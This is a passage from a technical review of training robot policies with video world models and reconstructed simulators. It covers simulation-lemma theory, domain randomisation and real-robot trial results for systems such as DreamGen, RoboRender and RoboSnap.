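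The team chose 14 behaviours that were absent from the recordings, including opening a microwave, ironing a shirt and using a vacuum cleaner. They generated 50 videos of each and trained a policy, GR00T N1, only on those videos. Over ten trials per task, this DreamGen policy averaged 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a baseline that was the same policy trained on the real pick-and-place recordings. On 13 further tasks in places where the team had taken photos but recorded no robot data, the DreamGen policy averaged 28.5% and the baseline 0%.

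These percentages include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in the pouring task, which is partly why the baseline scored above zero. Full credit also sometimes required less than the task's name suggests. For "light candle", the robot only had to grasp the lighter and approach the candle, and it still averaged 15%. The results are good evidence that a video model can supply rough movements nobody demonstrated on the robot, but they don't show that the robot could do these chores reliably.

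Jang and colleagues also added generated videos to small sets of real demonstrations. On four humanoid tasks, with 10 real demonstrations each (25 for folding), 300 generated videos per task raised the average from 37% to 46%. Using 100 real demonstrations per task and no generated ones gave 69%. The benefit varied by task:

| Humanoid task | Few real demonstrations | With generated videos added | 100 real demonstrations |
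|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Wiping up a spill | 37% | 49% | 50% |
| Folding a towel | 27% | 37% | 67% |
| Stacking bowls | 25% | 35% | 85% |

In a simulated kitchen, a policy trained only on 240,000 generated demonstrations succeeded 20.6% of the time. A policy trained on 720 of the benchmark's own demonstrations succeeded 17.4% of the time, and one trained on 2,400 succeeded 32.1% of the time, so each generated demonstration was far less useful than one from the benchmark. Generated data helped more as a supplement. Adding it to 7,200 benchmark demonstrations raised the success rate from 49.6% to 57.6%.

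A person can also steer a robot inside the world model, much as in a physics simulator. For each of three tasks, the 3D World Simulator study collected 100 demonstrations inside the model and another 100 on the real robot. Averaged over four types of policy, training on the simulated demonstrations worked about as well as training on the real ones. But the simulator itself needed about 200 recorded episodes, or two hours of robot data, for each task, so a developer who wants only one policy would not save any robot time. The savings would have to come from reusing the model, for example to train policies for new camera positions or to score them.

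### Reinforcement learning inside the model

A policy can also learn by trial and error inside a world model. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the new images, and the policy acts again. *PrimeSim* reports improving policies this way with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the policy makes several attempts from the same starting point, and training makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. Like a physics simulator, a world model can run these attempts in parallel from identical scenes.

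Rewards are harder to assign in a video model than in a physics simulator, which can use the mug's coordinates to check whether it is on the shelf. A video model has no coordinates, so another network usually has to judge success from the predicted images. Mirchandani and colleagues' success detector made mistakes even with real socks, so a network judging generated video could easily reward failures.

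Reinforcement learning can also exploit flaws in a world model, as it did with RialTo's misplaced toaster joint. If a mug in the model sticks to the gripper whenever the two come close, for example, the policy could raise its score by triggering that flaw, so gains inside the model need confirming on a real robot. Generating demonstrations is a safer use of an imperfect video model, because it copies the model's mistakes only as often as they happen to occur and doesn't search for more.

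### Planning and predicting at run time

A robot can use a world model to plan while it works. In model predictive control, software proposes many short sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the outcome of each and favours those that end closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first part of the resulting plan, looks again and replans. Frequent replanning limits how much errors build up, because each new round of predictions starts from a real observation.

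A version of the 3D World Simulator trained on Deform360, a dataset of 198 everyday objects with 215 hours of observations, could plan movements for a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a soft toy sloth without further training. None of these objects had been in the training data, and the robot arm was also new to the model. Its predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar objects, with an average point error of 12.1 mm over 150 steps, compared with 9.6 mm for familiar ones. A 12 mm error matters less when pushing a rope into place than when inserting a plug.

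World-action models build the prediction into the policy. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines one as a policy that starts from a pretrained video or world model and learns to output actions along with its predictions of the scene. *From Video to Action*, from the robot company 1X, describes a similar system for its NEO humanoid. The system generates a video of the robot following a written instruction, then derives the robot's movements from the video.

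Praxis-1, from the video-generation company Runway, predicts video and actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a 46.2% success rate over 1,200 episodes of NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark. FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9%, NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5, a vision-language-action model, 28.0%. With that many episodes, the lead over π0.5 is convincing, but the models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting video. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a field test with the robot maker Noble Machines, in which Praxis-1 learned to handle warehouse planks from thirty minutes of examples. It cleared a disordered pile in six of ten attempts.

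### Making simulator footage look real

The remaining use keeps the physics simulator and replaces only its images. In *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a motion planner first performs a task in an ordinary simulator. A video model then takes the simulated depth at each pixel, images of the simulated arm and a written description of the scene, and generates realistic footage in which everything moves as it did in the simulator. The actions are already known, so no inverse dynamics model is needed.

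Huang and colleagues trained the video model on about 130,000 clips of real robots. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on the generated footage and ran it on real robots, without using any real demonstrations of the tasks. One baseline used the simulator's own images and the other used domain randomisation, with varied textures and lighting. Across eight tasks with ten trials each, RoboRender averaged 71%, domain randomisation 20% and plain simulator images 10%.

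| Real-robot tasks | Simulator images | Domain randomisation | RoboRender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug, bowl, apple or egg, with clutter | 20% | 33% | 68% |
| The same four tasks without clutter | 48% | 70% | 80% |
| Opening a fridge or drawer | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Two tasks on robots absent from the video training | 0% | 15% | 70% |

Much of RoboRender's advantage in the first row comes from clutter. RoboRender inserted extra objects into its training footage, while the baselines trained on tidy tables. On a tidy table, its lead over domain randomisation shrinks to ten points, which could easily be chance with ten trials per task. The fridge and drawer results are much stronger. The handles look much like the surfaces behind them, and only the policy trained on realistic images could find them. Other video models also did worse on these tasks, with at best 30% on the drawer and 0% on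 the fridge.

The paper also reports a gain of 65 percentage points from a separate experiment, which used half of the simulated recordings for the opening tasks. Generating two videos per recording instead of one raised average success from 0% to 65%. Using all of the recordings, with one video each, gave 80%, so new appearances made up for much of the missing motion data, but not all of it. For the pick-and-place tasks, a second video raised success from 48% to 58%, and a third added nothing.

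### How learned simulators compare with physics simulators

Learned simulators have their clearest advantage with cloth and liquids, where, as Mei and colleagues point out, physics simulators rely on unrealistic simplifications. DreamGen's wiping and folding results and the 3D World Simulator's cloth and rope tasks support this for short tasks. The evidence for liquids is weaker, because DreamGen gave full marks for pouring without measuring where the water went. RoboRender lacks this advantage because its motion still comes from a physics engine.

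Contact forces are harder to learn from video, since a firm grip and a loose one can look the same. The 3D World Simulator therefore also uses touch sensors on the robot's fingertips, and it predicts their readings along with the scene. In the plug-and-socket task, where one hand hides the socket from the camera, policies trained on simulated images and touch did much better than policies trained on real images alone. This method needs recordings that include touch, which web video doesn't have.

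Speed varies greatly between models. DreamGen's 240,000 kitchen examples took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics cards, or about 20 minutes per example on one card. At the rate Yu and colleagues reported for Real2Render2Real, one card could render about a thousand demonstrations in 20 minutes, although the tasks and hardware differ. Newer systems are much faster. RoboRender's accelerated version produces a short clip from three cameras in 4.3 seconds on a single high-end card, and the 3D World Simulator makes 50 predictions a second. Small world-action models can now run on the robot itself. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports a control rate of 15 actions a second for a model with four billion parameters.

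A physics simulator also keeps an exact record of every object, so a mug in a closed drawer is still there when the drawer opens. In generated video, objects can appear, vanish or change shape, which Mei and colleagues classify as hallucinations. Working in three dimensions helps keep the views from different cameras consistent, but it does not record what is inside a drawer when no camera can see in.

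The two kinds of simulator also fail differently when an action is unlike anything in the training video. A physics engine applies the same laws to a careful grasp and a wild swing, so its errors come from bad values for things like friction. A video model has to extrapolate from its training video, which may include little footage of an arm sweeping a mug off a table because teleoperators mostly record competent attempts. The predicted mug might stay put or melt into the gripper. DreamGen's new behaviours show that a model can go beyond its robot recordings when web video includes the behaviour, as it does for pouring water. But those behaviours were requested in words and carried out competently, so they are weak evidence of how a model would handle the clumsy motor commands that a policy tries early in reinforcement learning.

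### The case for and against learned simulators

*Introducing Praxis-1* (Runway, 2026) argues for training robots on video because no company can teleoperate robots through every situation in every home, while people upload more footage of daily life each day than any robot laboratory could record. Runway expects a policy that has already learned from video how objects behave to need far less robot data. To test this, the company pretrained models on either web video or teleoperated robot video, then fine-tuned them to place objects. The average placement error was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video, which suggests that the two are equally useful for pretraining, at least on this task. But a 16 cm error would often miss the shelf, so the test is better evidence of the two sources' relative value than of how well either one works. Runway sells video models, so it has a commercial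 interest in the answer.

When Jang and colleagues replayed DreamGen's inferred actions in a digital twin of the humanoid, they found that most of the problems came from the generated videos rather than the action labels. They also compared four video generators, each with and without fine-tuning, and found that the versions that scored higher on following instructions and obeying physics tended to produce better policies in the simulated kitchen. If that holds on real robots, robotics will benefit from improvements in general video generation, including work paid for by film and advertising companies. This would not support the claim that robot simulations speed up general AI, because the benefit goes from general AI to robotics.

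Huang and colleagues are more sceptical of video models and leave the motion to a physics simulator. They object that DreamGen's written instructions give the video model little physical grounding and that software then has to infer the actions. They also consider general text-to-video models poor at cause and effect. Their results support this approach for drawers and fridges, whose mechanics are easy to simulate, but they acknowledge that soft objects remain difficult. Mei and colleagues are more hopeful about video models overall, but they regard violations of physics, poor instruction following and high computing costs as serious obstacles, especially where safety matters.

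The disagreement depends largely on how much robot data a video model still needs. Before fine-tuning, three of the four generators in Jang and colleagues' comparison followed the instruction in fewer than 7% of their videos. The fourth, NVIDIA's Cosmos, scored between 23% and 32% with one automated judge but under 7% with another. Fine-tuning on 100 robot recordings raised the best model's score for following instructions on new behaviours to about 72%. Larger systems use much more data. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. *OpenWAM* further trained a general video model on more than 10,000 hours of robot video before adding the part that outputs actions. That is about the size of Ye and colleagues' entire combined robot dataset.

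## What theory says about learning in an inaccurate simulator

Every simulator, whether it computes forces or generates video, predicts the next moment slightly wrongly, and a household task lasts for hundreds of moments. The simulation lemma, which theorists have used since about 2000, puts an upper limit on how much the accumulated errors can make a policy's value in the simulator differ from its value in reality. Value is the expected total of discounted rewards, which reinforcement learning tries to raise.

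### The simulation lemma

If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this maximum is 100.

The simulator's error, e, is the total variation distance between its predictions and reality, which is the most they disagree about the probability of any outcome of the next step. If a mug slips from the gripper with a probability of 2% in reality and 1% in the simulator, and nothing else differs, e is 0.01. The lemma uses the largest error in any situation.

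Let Δ be the largest possible gap between a policy's simulated and real values, from any starting point. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The policy acts in the same way at first and earns the same reward, so the whole gap comes from later steps, which γ discounts.
2. The simulator puts at most e of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong state can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ) more or less than the right one, so this mistake adds at most γe/(1 − γ).
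3. From the next state onwards the situation repeats, which adds at most γΔ.

So Δ ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γe/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single mistake can spoil all later rewards, and the other because a mistake can happen at any step.

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows a gap of about 10 out of 100 between the simulated and real scores. An error of 0.01 allows a gap of 99, so a policy with a perfect score in simulation might score almost nothing in reality.

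More simply, e can be treated as the chance, at each step, that the simulated run departs from the real one. The chance that they still agree after t steps is then (1 − e)ᵗ. A 30-second task at ten actions a second has 300 steps, so the chance of a departure by the end is 26% if e = 0.001 and 95% if e = 0.01.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this reasoning to improve the lemma. The usual derivation keeps adding errors for runs that have already departed, so the share of runs it counts as departed can exceed 100%. When the simulator's rewards are correct, the paper's bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

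| Error per step | Simulation lemma (γ = 0.99) | Lobel and Parr's bound (γ = 0.99) | Chance of departure in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 95% |

Nobody can tighten the new bound without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In a robot version of that case, a simulated gripper holds a mug forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the real gripper has a chance e of dropping the mug at each step and can never pick it up again. The worst case is therefore an error that always makes the simulator overestimate the reward and has permanent consequences.

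### Why training makes simulator errors worse

The lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance. Training, however, chooses the policy by its simulated score, and the simulator may score that policy too high and the policy that is best in reality too low. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss can be up to twice their bound, or about 18 points out of 100 when e is 0.001. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps H, where the loss is at most 2H²e. For 300 steps, that limit exceeds the maximum total reward once e passes 1/600.

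Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score also tends to select one whose score is too high, even if the simulator's errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Suppose many policies each succeed half the time in reality, and their simulated success rates are independently off by typically 10 percentage points. The highest simulated success rate would be about 65% on average among ten policies and about 82% among a thousand, but the chosen policy would still succeed only half the time on a real robot.

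Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They proved that when policies are trained on a random sample of simulators, the best score on the sample is, on average, at least as high as the best score achievable across all the simulators the sample was drawn from. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

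Their example is a passenger in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who adjusts the spring to keep the flight as low as possible. If most of the practice launches are by chance on Mars, the setting that works best in those launches will suit Mars too closely. More practice launches reduce this bias on average, but more simulators would not remove a flaw that they all share, such as treating a soft sponge as rigid.

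Reinforcement learning can also steer a policy towards such flaws, as it did with RialTo's toaster. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) analyses how bad this can get, using an imaginary agent that acts in the real environment and is rewarded at each step by the size of the simulator's prediction error. The highest total reward this agent could earn, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the gap between simulated and real value for every policy. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore still be dangerous if a policy can keep returning to the few places where the simulator is wrong.

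The same idea suggests a remedy: train a policy to find the simulator's errors, collect real data where they occur, and use it to correct the simulator. Dann and colleagues tested this on four standard control tasks, with an ordinary physics simulator standing in for reality. Policies trained only in the corrected model came close to the best possible score on all four. Policies trained in a baseline model, which was fitted for average accuracy to data from a reward-seeking policy, failed on three.

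In a separate test with a pendulum, the method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive situations from 0.178 to 0.081. In real-to-sim training, the same approach would mean spending measurement time on the drawer handle and the mug's grip, even if the wall behind them looked worse.

Policies can exploit a simulator's errors, but they don't always do so. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated swing-up task, and attributes this to short predictions and replanning at every step. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) also found that a policy was not exploiting its learned model. Runs of 200 steps inside that model were usable but trained worse policies than shorter runs, and 500-step runs were too inaccurate.

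Short runs help because they leave less chance of a departure. With e = 0.01, the chance is about 10% over ten steps, compared with 95% over 300. However, short runs need frequent new observations from the real environment, and a robot practising a whole task in a reconstructed kitchen gets none.

### What domain randomisation assumes

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's appearance and physics during training so that reality resembles one more variant. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. That result concerned appearance, and physics is harder because the robot's actions change what happens next.

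Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out when training with randomised physics should succeed without any real training data (*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*). They treat the simulator as a set of M versions with different physical properties, such as friction and mass, and assume that one version matches reality exactly. Each practice episode uses a version picked at random, which is not identified to the policy. Training then finds the policy with the best average score over all M versions.

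Memory matters because one image often cannot reveal the physics. A policy that sees only the current image has to use the same grip for a full mug and an empty one that look the same, while a policy with memory can lift the mug slightly, sense how it responds and adjust its grip. The policy can learn this test without anyone programming it, because identifying its surroundings and adapting to them raises its average score in training.

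To prove that this works, Chen, Hu and colleagues constructed a strategy that tries informative actions, rules out versions that do not fit the results, and then acts as if the most promising remaining version were true. If this strategy loses at most C in any version, its losses across all M versions add up to at most MC. The trained policy has the best average score, so its total loss is no higher, and its loss in the real version cannot exceed MC.

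The resulting upper bound on the loss over H steps is of the order of D√(M³H log(MH)), where D measures how many steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, making a task 100 times longer raises the bound only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth. Without memory, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to H, which means the policy never adapts.

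Three conditions are essential:

- **Reality must lie within the range.** If the reconstructed mug has no handle, no choice of friction will turn it into the real one. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a 2018 case with four-legged robots. Randomising the physics was not enough until engineers had improved the model of the motors, after which randomisation could cover the remaining uncertainty.
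- **The robot must be able to recover from mistakes.** Suppose it has to choose one of ten identical-looking options, only one of which ever pays, and cannot go back. It will choose wrongly nine times in ten, however well it has trained. Testing how a mug slides is useful only if the test does not break the mug.
- **Training must include enough versions close to reality.** With continuous quantities such as friction, an exact match has zero probability, so nearby versions have to be close enough. The limit is inversely proportional to their share of the training set. If an action helps in one version and hurts in thousands of others, the policy with the best average will never try it, even when the real world is the one where it helps.

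These conditions conflict, since a wider range is more likely to include reality but leaves less practice near it. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), Chen, Hu and colleagues' limit grows as N³ log N for N candidate simulators, so doubling the number of candidates raises the limit more than eightfold. The paper proposes using recordings from the real system to concentrate the range on plausible physics.

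Good average performance also does not ensure safety. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator in the range is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the trained policy breaks a safety limit in the real environment. If the simulators slightly underestimate how often an action causes damage, training can produce a policy that just meets the limit in simulation and exceeds it in reality.

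*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that known bounds also require a finite list of actions, whereas motor commands vary continuously. The clearest results for continuous commands come from linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus noise. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that domain randomisation can reach the best possible rate of improvement as real measurements accumulate, provided the range of randomisation shrinks to match the remaining uncertainty.

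Trusting the best estimate reaches the same rate, so any advantage of randomisation has to come when data are scarce. The team's numerical experiments suggest such an advantage, but the team has not proved it. Robust control, which prepares for the worst plausible system, can cope with even less data but tends to be overcautious as data accumulate. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) showed that, for the same class of systems, drawing new random systems at every training step leads to the best controller and works better than reusing a fixed set.

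### Why crude simulators can still work

In much of robotics, the simulation lemma gives no guarantee even when the simulator is accurate enough for the task. Suppose a simulator predicts that a mug will stop at exactly 20.0 cm, and it stops at 20.1 cm. A millimetre rarely matters when putting a mug on a shelf, but because the predicted and real outcomes differ, e is 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing. Dann and colleagues recommend error measures that account for how far apart the predicted and real outcomes are, especially for continuous quantities such as position.

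The lemma also treats every departure from the simulated run as a potential failure. But a policy that keeps correcting its aim can recover from many of them and still put the mug on the shelf.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, quantified how much performance a linear feedback system loses when its controller is designed as if an imperfect model were correct. The loss grows at most with the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the limit on the loss to a quarter. This happens because small deviations from the best controller barely change performance.

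The result holds only when the error is small enough for the controller to keep the system stable. It also relies on smooth behaviour, and contact is not smooth, since a slightly weaker grip can make a robot drop a mug. The result is therefore more encouraging for guiding an arm through the air than for grasping.

Many simulator errors have no effect on the task. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the camera image badly but ranks every policy correctly, as long as the static does not affect the policies' actions. This is why a reconstruction can omit most of a kitchen's physics and still be useful for practising with one drawer.

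Even a simulator too inaccurate to teach a task can help a robot learn it. Wagenmaker and colleagues, a group that includes Gupta, trained policies in simulation to explore in varied ways, then used them to collect data on the real robot. Pushing a puck to a target takes more precision than hitting it in various directions, so the exploration policies can still work when simulator errors make the finished skill fail. In six real trials, their method solved the puck task every time and direct transfer never did. They also proved that, for a certain class of problems, direct transfer with random variations can need a number of real episodes that grows exponentially with the task's length, while their method avoids this if the simulator is accurate enough. Their method still requires the robot to do some of its learning in the real world.

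### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these results can predict how often a given policy will put the mug on the shelf in a particular kitchen. The lemma requires the largest error over all situations, which nobody can measure in a scene reconstructed from a photo. Chen, Hu and colleagues have to assume that reality lies in the training range, and they also assume that training finds the best possible policy. Theory can still identify risky tasks, such as long ones with irreversible steps.

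Theory offers even less on new tasks. The simulation lemma compares two versions of one task, so a good result for mugs implies nothing about bowls. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved that no method of training across many similar environments can always find a policy that works well in all of them within a reasonable number of trials. This holds even when the environments have nearly identical physics and rewards, each is easy to solve separately, and a single policy does nearly as well as possible from the usual starting point in every one.

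The simulation lemma therefore measures the wrong kind of similarity for predicting generalisation. Malik and colleagues did find a sufficient condition for environments that share the same predictable physics, which is that one policy must be nearly optimal from every state, including those it reaches only after a mistake. Real tasks may often have more helpful structure than the worst case, since many objects have handles and most drawers slide. Only trials with unfamiliar objects and tasks can measure how much of that structure a policy learns from reconstructed scenes.

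## Robot trials of policies trained in reconstructed scenes

Researchers have tested policies from six reconstruction systems on physical robots, in conditions that vary widely in how much they differ from the scene where each policy was trained. In the easiest tests, the robot works in the reconstructed location and only the positions of the objects change. Harder tests change the lighting or the camera, swap in a mug the policy has never seen, or rearrange the table. The hardest tests involve a task that nobody demonstrated. Most trials so far have been among the easier ones, and success in one kind of test doesn't guarantee success in the next.

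### The reconstructed scene with objects moved

RialTo provides the clearest evidence that practice in a simulated copy of a room helps a robot work in that room. Torne and colleagues used one Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper and a single depth camera. The tasks included putting a book on a shelf, putting a plate in a rack and opening a drawer. The team tested the robot first with the objects, and sometimes the robot itself, in new starting positions, then with added clutter, and finally with interference during the attempt, such as moving the target or pushing the drawer shut. Each result averages at least ten attempts per task.

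| Condition | Imitation from 15 demonstrations | RialTo |
|---|---|---|
| Objects moved | 25% | 91% |
| Clutter added | 11% | 77% |
| Interference during the attempt | 5% | 75% |

The relative difference is largest under interference, as expected from covariate shift. RialTo's policies, which were trained from many starting positions in simulation, retried missed grasps and corrected misaligned objects.

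The comparison slightly favors RialTo, which in these runs used 15 demonstrations recorded in simulation in addition to the 15 real ones given to the imitation policy. The extra demonstrations probably explain little of the gap, because on four tasks RialTo did about equally well when it started from real demonstrations alone. When Torne and colleagues gave imitation learning 50 demonstrations on the book task, it reached 40%, 30% and 20% in the three conditions, compared with 90%, 70% and 60% for RialTo.

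Those 50 demonstrations took a person an hour and 45 minutes. RialTo took less of a person's time, with half an hour for its demonstrations and about 15 minutes of work on the scene, but it then needed roughly two days of computing.

Zhao and colleagues tried the same idea with a single photo per scene. They generated 200 simulated demonstrations each of moving a banana from a cluttered surface into a sink and pouring soda from a can into a cup. A Franka arm then attempted each task ten times, and the team reports high success rates for both. The objects started at random positions within a square only 6 cm wide, so the policies faced much less variation than RialTo's. The team also had a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up a cube by carrying out actions worked out in a scene built from its head camera, though this was more a demonstration of feasibility than a measurement of performance.

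Real2Render2Real skips contact physics and renders the robot's movements directly. Yu and colleagues compared policies trained on its output with policies trained on teleoperation in 1,050 attempts on a physical robot. Policies trained on renderings derived from one human demonstration matched those trained on 150 teleoperated demonstrations. Matching them took far more data, up to 1,000 rendered demonstrations per task. At the reported speeds, however, one graphics card could render 1,000 demonstrations in about 20 minutes, after ten minutes of set-up, while a person would need about an hour and a half to record 150.

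The 1,050 attempts cover several tasks, two kinds of policy and several amounts of data, so each comparison uses far fewer attempts. The result is also limited to objects that a gripper can hold firmly, where leaving out the physics does the least harm. Within those limits, it suggests that for some everyday tasks policies mainly need varied images paired with sensible movements, and that accurate forces matter less.

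### The right scene or many generic ones

Torne and colleagues tested whether reconstructing a particular drawer is worthwhile, or whether practice on other drawers would do just as well. They prepared four drawers from an online library of 3D models, which took about as much human effort as the reconstruction. A policy trained on those four opened the real target drawer 10% of the time, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the reconstruction.

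This experiment shows which option works better when someone has an afternoon to prepare a robot to open one particular drawer. It does not show that generic training fails in general, because four drawers is a very small training set. Torne and colleagues conclude that training a robot to open any drawer would take considerably more data.

URDFormer makes the same comparison more broadly, on five real cabinets of different sizes and layouts. Chen and colleagues photographed each cabinet, predicted its structure, and trained policies on variations of the predicted cabinet with different doors, drawers, handles and textures. They used no real demonstrations. The baseline was ordinary domain randomisation over randomly generated cabinets, scaled to the real cabinet's size. A UR5 arm then attempted two tasks per cabinet, five times each.

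| Cabinets | Generic cabinets | Variations of the predicted cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Three complex cabinets (A, B and C) | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Cabinet D | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cabinet E, with a single drawer | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 9 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

On the simplest cabinet, generic training worked almost as well as training in a reconstructed scene, but it failed completely on the three most complex cabinets. An instruction such as "open the top middle drawer" depends on the cabinet's layout, and the random cabinets used in generic training seldom have a matching one. The failures are a practical example of the theoretical condition that the range of training scenes must include the real one.

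The policies did not need an exact copy, since the predicted cabinets contained visible mistakes. When Chen and colleagues instead worked out the arm's movements in the predicted cabinet and replayed them on the real one, without training a policy, the robot succeeded less often. Training on variations seems to have made errors in the prediction less harmful, which is also the purpose of digital cousins. Opening and closing worked 34 times in 40, but putting an object into a drawer or taking one out worked only 5 times in 10.

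### Simulation alone and mixed with real data

SimFoundry and RoboSnap both compared policies trained on simulated data alone, on real data alone, and on both together, which is called co-training. Their results seem at first to conflict.

Ranawaka and colleagues report near-perfect scores for SimFoundry policies trained without real demonstrations of the task. A two-armed YAM robot placed a pot on a stove with 99% success. A single Franka arm, in the standard set-up of the DROID dataset, put a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl with 100% success. Zhang and colleagues report much lower scores for two vision-language-action models trained only on RoboSnap's simulated data. Over ten real tasks, π0.5 averaged 17% success and its predecessor, π0, averaged 15%.

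The near-perfect scores come from SimFoundry's easiest tasks. The π0.5 model that Ranawaka and colleagues fine-tuned to stack dishes had already been trained on DROID's real recordings, and it stacked the dishes 48% of the time before any training on SimFoundry data. It never succeeded on the two harder single-arm tasks, storing a marker in a drawer and throwing a cup into a lidded bin. Both take four steps, from opening the container to closing it.

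| Real-robot success (π0.5 / π0) | Simulation only | Real only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFoundry, stacking dishes | 96% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| SimFoundry, average of marker and bin | 20% / 2% | 54% / 34% | 94% / 78% |
| RoboSnap, average of ten tasks | 17% / 15% | 33% / 29% | 42% / 43% |

If we exclude the results with dishes, training in simulation alone did poorly in both projects, which removes most of the conflict between them. The difference in the results from combined data still needs explaining. Adding simulated data improved on real data alone by about 40 points in SimFoundry, but by 9 to 13 in RoboSnap.

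Several differences could contribute. Ranawaka and colleagues used 50 real demonstrations per task, and Zhang and colleagues used 30. SimFoundry's simulated demonstrations started from a person steering the simulated robot, while a motion planner produced RoboSnap's. A person also spent a few minutes correcting each SimFoundry scene, and the training included nine variations of the objects.

The amount of training differed too. SimFoundry's models processed about 2.6 million examples (10,000 training steps of 256 each), while RoboSnap's processed 240,000 (15,000 steps of 16 each). Ranawaka and colleagues also tested versions of the policy in simulation during training and put the best one on the robot, whereas Zhang and colleagues always used the version from the same training step. Neither paper separates the effects of these factors, and the tasks were different, so the figures don't show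 which system makes better scenes.

Data that produce 2% success alone can add 44 points in a mixture, probably because each source makes up for what the other lacks. Simulated demonstrations cover many starting positions but repeat the same small errors, such as a slightly inaccurate handle or a motor that responds too quickly. A few dozen real demonstrations cover few positions but don't contain these errors.

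RialTo's results are consistent with this. In tests with interference, adding 15 real demonstrations to the last stage of training, instead of 15 simulated ones, raised success 3.5-fold on the book task and twofold on the plate task. The real demonstrations made no difference for the mug and the drawer, where the simulation was apparently close enough to reality. Without real demonstrations, the gripper tended to pass very close to the book or plate and sometimes knocked it over. Policies trained with real demonstrations left more space, as the human demonstrators had.

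### How much real data to mix in

Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of real and simulated demonstrations while keeping everything else fixed. Each task had 30 real demonstrations and 4,000 simulated ones, half of which included deliberate changes in conditions such as lighting and camera position. During training, software drew examples from each source in set proportions. A Franka Research 3 robot then attempted each task 30 times per policy, so each average covers 300 attempts.

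| Share of training examples from real demonstrations | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| 60% | 41.7% | 42.7% |
| 20% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| 0% | 17.3% | 15.0% |

The 60% mixture did best for both models. Each average covers 300 attempts, so this mixture's lead over real data alone is unlikely to be due to chance, especially for π0. The 20% mixture's small lead could easily be due to chance.

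Real demonstrations made up less than 1% of the recordings, so giving them a 60% share means training on each one thousands of times. Pooling all the recordings without reweighting them would have come close to the bottom row. Anyone who generates simulated data in bulk therefore has to decide how heavily to weight the real data.

The best proportion probably depends on the set-up. Because the total amount of training was fixed, the model trained on the 20% mixture saw a third as many real examples as the one trained on the 60% mixture. The 20% mixture might have done better with a longer run. The team didn't test any proportion between 60% and 100%. Simulated data might also add much less with 500 real demonstrations instead of 30.

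Averages also hide large differences between tasks. With π0.5, the 60% mixture raised success at closing a laptop from 50% to 80%, but lowered it from 23% to 17% on another task in the same setting. The second stage of a microwave task succeeded at most 10% of the time, whichever mixture or model was used.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by comparing RoboSnap with RoboEngine on two of the tasks, putting a spoon in a pot and closing the laptop. RoboEngine gives real demonstrations new backgrounds but adds no new movements.

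| Training data for π0.5 | Spoon in pot | Closing a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| With RoboEngine's repainted demonstrations | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| With RoboSnap, no realistic background | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| With full RoboSnap | 50.0% | 80.0% |

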